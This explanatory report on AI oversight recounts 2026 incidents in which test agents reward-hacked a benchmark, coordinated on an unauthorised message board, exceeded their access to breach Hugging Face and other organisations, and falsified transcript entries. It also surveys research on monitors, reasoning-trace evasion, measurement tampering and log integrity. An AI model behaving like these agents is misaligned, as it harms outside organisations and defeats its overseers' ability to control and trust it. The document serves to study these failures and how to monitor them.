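| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
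| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity brought the service down | OpenAI opened a security incident, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regained internet access | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and, a day later, to connect it with Hugging Face |

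OpenAI's decisive alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, 11 days after the second message board appeared, and 8 days after the break-in began. By then, Hugging Face had already announced that it had been attacked.

The delay is worse than it looks, because the staff who handled the June alert had already seen the essential facts and correctly identified an improvised message board. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that it existed or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In terms of the three questions about a channel, people could read and cut this one, but the knowledge that they should cut it did not reach those in charge.

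The clean-up in early July also shows how hard it is to securely reset a system that learns. OpenAI's repairs wiped the message board, but cleaning servers does not change a model's parameters. The research model had trained during the weeks when a board and internet access existed, and its agents built a new board within a day or so of the restart. On 13 July agents obtained one of the rebuilt service's digital keys, and on 19 July agents from a different internal model used key material left behind by earlier activity to regain administrator access.

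The figures for the size of the operation come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI for six days. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the review to the period from 7 to 13 July, so these figures leave out the events of May and June and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster.

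Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their websites.

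The attack began as cheating on a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had correctly solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), agents found within four hours a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of that effort.

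That effort was unnecessary even for getting a high score. Agents had read a public description of the test, in which the scorer also checks how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's own version didn't check this, so the cheats would have passed days earlier. An overseer who expects an agent to stop at the easiest way to a high grade is assuming that the agent knows how the grading works.

### Tests that people left connected

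The other companies' cases began with human error. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest test was in April, three to four months before the disclosure. Reuters reported a fourth case in September.

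In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test and changed something there. Irregular, an outside firm that tests Meta's models, had accidentally given the model internet access. Meta says the model did not escape from a sandbox, according to Tom's Guide, which also reports that Meta has not named the affected company or explained the change. Google also traced its incident to a test environment that people had left connected to the internet.

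Miner also links Anthropic's cases to Irregular. If that is right, one supplier's set-up errors affected at least two of the largest developers, and the supplier was a shared service like the package server. Each developer could inspect its own network carefully and still miss the fault.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in July and August. Cross also reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That is 8.2%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. Unlike the study, the five disclosed cases are little help in estimating how often agents do this, because nobody has published how many tests ended without an incident.

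### Recognising a limit, or mistaking a real system for the exercise

An agent might attack a real company because it mistakes the company for part of an exercise. A cybersecurity test tells an agent to break into systems, and if somebody has left the test environment connected to the internet, there may be nothing to show the agent where the exercise ends. An agent might also have enough information to see that a target is off limits and attack it anyway. Clearer labels and a working firewall would probably prevent most of the mistaken attacks, but an agent that has noticed a limit and continued may look for a way around the next one.

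The reasoning traces that OpenAI published in August fit poorly with early accounts of the case, which leaned towards an innocent explanation. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. In the traces, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then cited its goal as a reason to go on. A second wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. It continued after another agent posted a message with a go-ahead and a deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

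Other agents on the same board decided the opposite. Some called the activity unethical and left, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, though many may just have been busy with other things. The traces therefore show that agents in the same environment had access to information about the limit, and that it changed what some of them did.

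Trajectory Labs, a research company, told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to problems that do not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test owned by Epoch AI, and repeatedly instructed them never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of a BleepingComputer report, describes how the agents probed Epoch AI's live website on 20 October and some posed as its staff, although nobody had told them to do either. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

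Those agents can't have mistaken the real site for the exercise, since they had been offered the exercise and left it. Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a channel for agents to contact its staff. In three hours, Epoch AI received 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had prepared. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The agents had also been told never to stop, so the case is a poor guide to how agents behave with ordinary instructions.

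### Misconfiguration and misaligned behaviour

Meta blames the test's configuration. On this reading, an agent did what agents are meant to do in a cybersecurity test, but somebody had forgotten to close a connection. OpenAI gives more weight to misaligned behaviour, meaning that its models pursued their tasks in ways the company did not intend. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

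OpenAI names four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Its best evidence comes from training, before the test. Cheating that involved searching for hidden files or probing the limits of tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it gained access to the original and copied it. The agent received a high reward, so training reinforced this behaviour, as we would expect from Turner's account.

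There is also good evidence that configuration matters. OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. The company had also built monitors that read its models' reasoning traces, but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it used in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitors by studying this incident.

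A hundredfold reduction can still be too small at the scale on which developers test. Redwood Research puts the number of agents in the ExploitGym experiments in the tens of thousands. Suppose 20,000 agents run and each has a 1% chance of attacking the infrastructure. About 200 will do so. After a hundredfold reduction the expected number is 2, and the probability of at least one attack is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%.$$

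If the agents share a message board, one success is enough for all of them.

The two readings mostly explain different things. An open connection explains how a model could reach a stranger's server, and the model's training helps explain why it attacked once it got there. Investigators at METR and Redwood seem to agree, since Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

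OpenAI's changes address both. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and later began moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes with less internet access. It now requires staff to monitor reasoning traces whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also adding training rewards for agents that report a broken task or stop safely, and teaching models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. Anthropic halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

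Training a model to avoid one failure may cause another. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an event that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. After a context reset, an agent wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

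In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computers. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Under that definition, OpenAI had lost control by 8 July at the latest, because it could no longer constrain its agents. It could still stop the test on the day it decided to, but it did not finish finding and shutting down every copy of the model until 29 July. For most of the summer, it lacked accurate information about what was running.

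### What a proof can settle beforehand

All this detection would matter less if developers could prove a system safe before running it. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no such proof is possible in general. They start from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish.

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program finishes. Suppose one could, and call it Halt. Someone could then write a program $G$ that reads the text of any program $x$ and uses Halt to check whether $x$ finishes when given its own text. $G$ runs forever if Halt's output is yes, and finishes if it is no. When given its own text, $G$ therefore finishes exactly if Halt's output is that it doesn't, so Halt is wrong about $G$.

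Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the halting problem to the detection of harm. Let $R$ be a program, $D$ its input, and suppose that a checker $\text{Harm}(R, D)$ always finishes and always answers correctly whether running $R$ on $D$ would harm people. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any program $T$ and input $I$.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then, once $T$ has finished, does something harmful.
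3. Running $T$ in isolation harms nobody, so HaltHarm causes harm exactly if $T$ finishes.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. Its answer also settles whether $T$ finishes:

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

5. Because $T$ and $I$ were arbitrary, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no such checker exists.

For example, let $T$ search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and finish if it finds one. Mathematicians have looked for centuries and don't know whether such a number exists. A perfect harm-checker would have to determine whether it does in order to classify HaltHarm as dangerous or not.

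A sensible overseer would refuse to run that program. The theorem rules out a checker that correctly classifies every program, but it allows one that returns either "proved safe" or "not proved" and is always right when it returns "proved safe". Such a checker will reject some harmless programs, and people can decide whether that is acceptable. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment does not allow these rejections, because it requires a strategy that stops the machine when it would cause harm and lets it act otherwise. Without the second requirement, keeping the machine switched off would count as containment.

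The paper uses "busy beavers" to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. These are programs for a very simple computer that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The record-holding five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and when the paper appeared nobody knew whether another could beat it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no five-state machine can run longer and still stop. The general problem of determining whether a program stops is undecidable, but people solved it for this finite class by working through the hard cases.

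Engineers routinely prove properties of restricted programs. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the use of formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, in train scheduling. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control the most advanced systems, but he accepts that people can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code and control it fully.

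Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricting a superintelligent machine would defeat its purpose. People want such a machine for problems like epidemics and poverty, so it would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a serious objection to proving the machine harmless. It is weaker for a closed digital system, because the designers choose what the system can read, and it hardly applies to the sandbox around the system. A gate that passes only numbers between 0 and 100 is a short program, and a proof that it does so holds for any agent behind it.

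Even a proof about the gate leaves two gaps. It doesn't cover the hardware beneath the gate or the package server beside it, so somebody still has to find everything in $B^*$. There is also no formal definition of "harm" that a checker could use. An engineer can prove that a program never writes outside one folder, but whether the training code in that folder will produce a safe model is a question about the world, and it would be just as hard to answer if every program were certain to finish.

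### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Where proof isn't available, developers can make a reasoned case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that six British industries already used. In a safety case, the developer argues in writing that a system's probability of causing a catastrophe, in a particular setting and for a limited time, is below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%. An evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, then assesses the case.

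"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures may prevent it, the system may be trustworthy enough not to try, or other AI systems with a good record may judge it safe. Isolation is a control argument, on the grounds that a sandbox leaves the system only a few well-monitored ways to interact with the world. The paper rates control arguments as a group strong for the confidence they could give, and moderate to strong both for how soon developers could make them and for how well they would apply to very powerful systems.

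To make a control argument, developers assume that the system will pursue its best available strategy for getting past the controls. A red team, people who play the attacker, looks for those strategies and tries to show that none would work. The team has the advantage of knowing the controls and being able to retry. But Clymer and colleagues doubt that developers could show that the team is good enough once AI systems can devise plans that people wouldn't think of. In 2024 they could cite GPT-4 as a system that seemed far from able to copy itself out of a company's servers. The July attack used several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the makers of the software had known about, so AI systems are now much closer to being able to do this than they were two years ago.

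An isolation argument for ExploitGym would probably have failed at a later step as well. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to examine what each part of a system could do alone, and then what the parts could do together. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work separately. A developer analysing one agent in one sandbox would have had no reason to consider 1,200 of them sharing passwords and dividing up the work, unless somebody had noticed that they could all write to the same service.

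Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking a safety case after approval and to withdraw approval if its assumptions fail. OpenAI's assumption that its agents could not communicate failed on 12 May, and an internal team saw signs of this by the end of the month. Under this rule, the tests would have needed a new justification before ExploitGym ran in June. On 26 August the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards and collect evidence of alignment.

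## What logs, replays and reasoning traces tell an overseer

Auditors can withdraw approval from a safety case only if they learn that one of its assumptions has failed, and they mostly learn this from records. A closed digital system can supply unusually good records. Everything on the research agent's servers is already data, unlike the wind that hits a delivery drone, so in principle the researcher can save all of it, run it again, restore an earlier version or stop the agent halfway through a job.

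| What people can do | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Log everything | Logging software that covers every channel and that the agent cannot edit | An action passes through a service that keeps no log, or someone deletes old entries to save space |
| Replay a run exactly | The same model, random seed, inputs and order of arithmetic | A tool returns something different the second time, or the rounding differs |
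| Roll back | A saved copy from before the fault | Information has already left, or every saved copy contains the fault |
| Test a copy | A copy of everything that affects the agent's behaviour | The agent recognises the copy and behaves differently |
| Pause | A way to halt every process the agent started | A process keeps running elsewhere, or waiting itself does harm |

A training program can be paused safely because this only leaves some processors idle, unlike a drone, which falls if its motors stop. Pausing is no longer safe when people depend on the agent from minute to minute, as they would if it ran a hospital's booking system.

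Rollback depends on how soon somebody notices the fault. If a company took 54 days to notice, as OpenAI did, but kept saved copies for only 30 days, it would have none from before its agents first reached the internet.

### Repeating a run

A language model chooses each token partly at random. The software takes its random numbers from a sequence that a starting number, the seed, completely determines. If $u_t$ is the random number at step $t$, the agent's action is

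$$a_t = \pi(h_t, u_t).$$

With the same seed and history, the same model takes the same action. If the tools also return the same results, the next history is the same too, so the whole run repeats.

In practice the arithmetic can differ slightly, because computers round. In the most common high-precision number format, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ comes out as 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ comes out as 1. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order depending on what else it is processing. Usually this changes nothing, but occasionally it tips the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, and from there the runs diverge. Suppose this happens on average once in 100,000 tokens. The probability that a run of a million tokens repeats exactly is then

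$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-10} \approx 0.005\%.$$

An investigator studying one particular run can avoid this problem by feeding the recorded text back into the model instead of having it generate new text. The model then repeats very nearly the same internal computation at each step.

A replay in which the model chooses again shows how it tends to behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind using 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI kept each earlier conversation fixed and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new final turn, while another model simulated the results of their tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

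When a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a perfect simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though several models produced that traffic, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that it behaves better. However, a model's awareness of a test may not appear in its written reasoning.

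The gap is wider in purpose-built tests. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a November study in which OpenAI checked six of its models for this awareness. It appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of Codex. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

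### When the agent can write to the log

A log of the actual run avoids the problem of realism, but its value depends on how often a bad run leaves a clean log. Suppose 1% of runs are bad and 99% of good runs leave a clean log. Let $q$ be the probability that a bad run does so too. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.01\,q}{0.01\,q + 0.99 \times 0.99}.$$

A clean log looks the same to an overseer whether or not the agent can write to it, but its value as evidence depends on $q$, the probability that a bad run leaves a clean log. Suppose 1% of runs are bad and good runs always leave clean logs. If the agent can't write to the log, $q$ might be 5%, and a clean log lowers the chance of a bad run from 1% to about 0.05%. If the agent can write to the log, $q$ might be 90%, and the chance falls only to about 0.9%.

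Alarms also become less useful, as the numbers for 10,000 runs show.

| | Bad runs leave a clean log 5% of the time | Bad runs leave a clean log 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logs | 9,806, of which 5 are from bad runs | 9,891, of which 90 are from bad runs |
| Suspicious logs | 194, of which 95 are from bad runs | 109, of which 10 are from bad runs |

About half of the alarms are real when the log is protected, but fewer than one in ten are when it is writable. With so few real alarms, an overseer who investigates every one will soon be tempted to stop. The number of alarms alone is also misleading, because it falls when the log gets worse.

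An agent doesn't have to lie for $q$ to be high. The research agent's code printed its own timings, so a bug that spoiled the run could also make the log look normal. But deliberate falsification has now also happened outside experiments designed to test for it. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face incident contained falsified entries, all small in scale. The reasoning they read was always about deceiving the automated scorer, never people, but a person who later relied on the same transcript would also have been misled.

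### The diamond and the camera

A false log would matter less if people could ask the system what happened and get a true answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is hard, using the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's defences, which are too complicated for the owner to follow. The system contains a predictor, a model that predicts what a camera in the vault will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed series of actions. The owner rates the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video gets the best rating.

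The video can show a diamond in place because the burglar was stopped, because the diamond was replaced with a fake, or because the camera was tampered with so that it always shows a diamond. A model that correctly predicts the tampered camera's false picture must contain information about the tampering that the video leaves out. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge.

They consider training an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can provide correct answers only for situations they understand. Let $z$ be what the predictor has worked out about the vault, $v$ the video and $a$ the actions. Training could produce either of two reporters:

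$$\text{direct translator: } T(z), \qquad \text{human simulator: } H(v, a).$$

The direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. In every training example the person's conclusion is right, so $T(z) = H(v, a)$ and both reporters get the same score. They give different answers only when people can't detect the tampering, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces them.

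Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but they don't want to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous for people to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The same problem arises if the researcher asks the research agent whether the timed run used all the data. If she trained it on runs she had checked by hand, its answers might be based on what its code did or on what she would believe after reading its report, and she can't tell which until a run fools her.

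None of this proves that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible situation in which a method fails, and they assume a predictor that reasons in a simple, orderly way. They expected significant progress by the end of 2022, but the general problem still appears to be open. A later proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, would examine how the model arrives at its prediction that the camera will show a diamond, and raise an alarm if the reason is unlike the usual one. This method doesn't need a truthful reporter.

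### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond problem into tests for language models. One of its four datasets contains short computer programs in which a "vault" starts with a diamond. A protector and a robber then change the vault, and three measurements check its shiniest object, its hardest object and its printed description. The paper uses the term "fake positive" for a case in which all three measurements indicate a diamond but the diamond is gone.

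The detector learns from simple programs, whose measurements people can trust, and from harder ones, without being given their true outcomes. Its score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real diamond above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

Disagreement between the measurements suggests that somebody interfered with at least one of them. Suppose an agent tampers with all three and succeeds with each one 80% of the time, independently. The probability that it succeeds with all three is $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$, but in another 48% of cases it succeeds with only one or two, and the measurements disagree. Roger and colleagues used failed attempts like these as examples of tampering to train a detector. It beat simple methods on the diamond programs and performed best on two other datasets, though on those two it fell well short of a detector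 trained on the true answers.

In their most realistic dataset, the task is to judge whether a program that passes all its tests is correct. None of the techniques came close to the detector trained on the true answers. This dataset contains no failed tampering to learn from. The result is discouraging for the research agent's overseer, who faces a very similar problem. It is also somewhat dated, since the models were small and people built the examples by hand instead of training an AI system to tamper.

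### Reasoning traces from 2025 to Astra

Many AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language, and reading it seems a much simpler way to find out what they know. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that these traces offer a unique opportunity to catch an intention to misbehave. It adds that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity might be fragile, so it recommends that developers consider how each design decision affects how well the traces can be monitored.

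AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A reasoning trace improves monitorability only if the model has to write down the reasoning that matters and can't easily write something else instead.

Even early results showed that reasoning traces were incomplete. In April 2025 tests described by Exame, Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These figures may understate how faithful traces are. Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, other measures rated more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations as faithful.

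In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* provided reassuring evidence that models had little control over their reasoning traces. Its test pairs ordinary problems with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. By September, little of that reassurance remained. For traces of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking had followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

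Astra also relies less on its reasoning trace than earlier models did. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI had models solve mathematics problems without any written working, so a person or program that reads traces would have had nothing to check. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

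OpenAI measures monitorability by having another model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first model did. Its score depends on the share of bad cases the monitor catches and the share of good cases it clears. In essence it multiplies the two:

$$\text{score} = \text{share caught} \times \text{share cleared}.$$

The protected log in the earlier example would score $0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.94$, and the writable one $0.10 \times 0.99 \approx 0.10$. On this kind of measure, Astra's traces were less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most trace lengths. Most of the difference came from short or empty traces, and in most tests it disappeared when both models wrote long ones. It remained in two tests because Astra gave a seemingly independent reason for an answer that something else had influenced.

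Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor. In one test this was because Astra was worse at concealing what it had done, which is not a reliable safeguard. Monitors can detect many destructive acts, such as wiping a database, from actions alone, but actions are poor evidence of motive. If an agent does badly on a safety test, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

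OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that models of Astra's class could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, and that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to try. It reports no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. So for now, when a task requires a model to reason at length in writing, a monitor can see that reasoning. This protection weakens as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

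AISI has found a similar trend with monitors that see only actions. In its weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of all runs succeeded without an alert. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Monitors caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

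Giving a monitor more text doesn't necessarily help. In one simulated security test, a newer OpenAI model missed 19% of Astra's violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. If 1% of runs are bad and the monitor clears 99% of good ones, a cleared run has a 0.19% chance of being bad in the first case and 0.52% in the second. Exame notes that OpenAI didn't explain the drop in detection or say how many records it covered, so the result may not hold elsewhere. In OpenAI's own standard tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that a model sometimes admits a violation in its reasoning, which helps the monitor, and sometimes justifies it convincingly, which misleads the monitor.

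Developers expect reasoning traces to become even weaker evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a trace to stronger basic language prediction and to some changes in model design. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its trace. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried about Astra's looped Transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They were less concerned about Astra than about competitors who might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's own tests that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening,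 some faster than anticipated.

### Reading activity inside the model

An overseer with access to the model itself can also examine its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that people train on these numbers. If $x$ is the list of activations at some point in the text, a simple probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

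where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The probe might estimate, for example, the probability that a program's tests passed for the wrong reason. Because the model can reprocess recorded text, an investigator can apply a new probe to last month's run if the company has kept the text and the exact model.

Probing a model's activations adds evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. If Astra works out an answer while describing a sunlit desk, the computation still takes place in its activations. Most of the detectors that Roger and colleagues tested were probes of this kind. One of their methods first strips the activations of information about whether all the measurements are positive, so the probe has to find some other difference between a real diamond and a fake.

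But a probe has the same weakness as the reporter in the vault. People have to train it on cases where they know the truth, and it may learn a pattern that holds only in those cases. In one of Roger and colleagues' datasets, some probes trained on the trusted examples did worse than chance on the harder ones, scoring well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate fakes above real successes.

Retraining can also change how a model stores information, so people have to recheck an old probe on each new model. If developers trained a model to satisfy its probe, the model could learn to produce good readings without having the property the probe is meant to detect.

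How well such methods work today depends on what people use them to find. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how people audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents. In an informal personal comment on that work, Jordan Taylor writes that when researchers give a model a hidden goal and the model is aware of it, methods that examine the model's internals can usually find it. He adds that present conditions may be unusually easy. A goal that nobody planted is harder to find, because researchers don't know what to train a probe to look for.

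OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring, among other alternatives, in case reasoning traces become less reliable. Customers who reach a model only through a company's servers can't use this method because they see only the model's text.

### What makes a record independent

The research agent's servers could produce a better record of the timed run without anyone reading activations. Suppose the full dataset is eight terabytes and the program should read it once. The storage machine counts the data it sends out, and it counts only two terabytes for the suspicious run. Software that the agent can't edit records this count on the storage machine, and the researcher can compare it with the known size of the dataset. Such a low count would be hard to explain if the program had read the data as it should. A count of eight terabytes wouldn't prove that the run was honest, because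 the agent could read the full dataset and train on only two terabytes of it.

Where people keep the record matters most for later changes. A common safeguard gives each log entry $e_k$ a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

$$f_k = F(f_{k-1}, e_k),$$

where $F$ is a function that makes it practically impossible to find a different entry with the same fingerprint. If someone alters entry 40, every fingerprint from $f_{40}$ onwards changes. An administrator who keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint on another machine will notice the mismatch. The safeguard does nothing about an entry that was false when the system wrote it, so it would protect the research agent's timings from later edits without making them true.

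The model that reads the record should be independent too. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, so one could monitor another poorly. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI believes this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

The earlier arithmetic shows how much it matters that logs fail independently. If bad runs leave a protected log clean 5% of the time, one clean protected log lowers the chance that a run was bad to about 0.051%. Adding a clean log that the agent can write to lowers it only to 0.046%, because bad runs leave that log clean 90% of the time. Adding a second clean protected log with unrelated faults instead lowers it to about 0.003%. But if both protected logs pass through one server, and a fault there makes both look clean in 4% of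 bad runs, the second log lowers the chance only to about 0.041%.

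## How much of the activity people can review

The research agent's protected log helps only if the researcher reads it. She can read one agent's log in a morning, but Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform in August 2026.

Let $N$ be the number of agents, $w$ the pages each one writes per hour and $r$ the pages a person can read per hour. Reading everything then takes

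$$\text{readers} = \frac{N w}{r}.$$

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that each agent writes one page an hour and a person can read 30 in that time. The company would need 1,000 people reading at all times. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so the company would have to employ about 4,200 readers.

The estimate of one page an hour per agent is probably too low. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour. At a quarter of a page per decision, the company would need about 11,000 people reading at once.

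People review very little of this activity. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. Business Today reports that the software flags one to two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. A person sees about one transcript in every one to two million. That may be enough if the software sorts them well, but reviewers can't judge how well it sorts from those 50 cases, because the software selected all of them.

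### Reading a random sample

To find out what the software misses, people have to read some transcripts that it didn't select. Call one agent's work on one task a run, and let $p$ be the share of runs that are bad. If a person reads $n$ runs chosen at random and recognises every bad one, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

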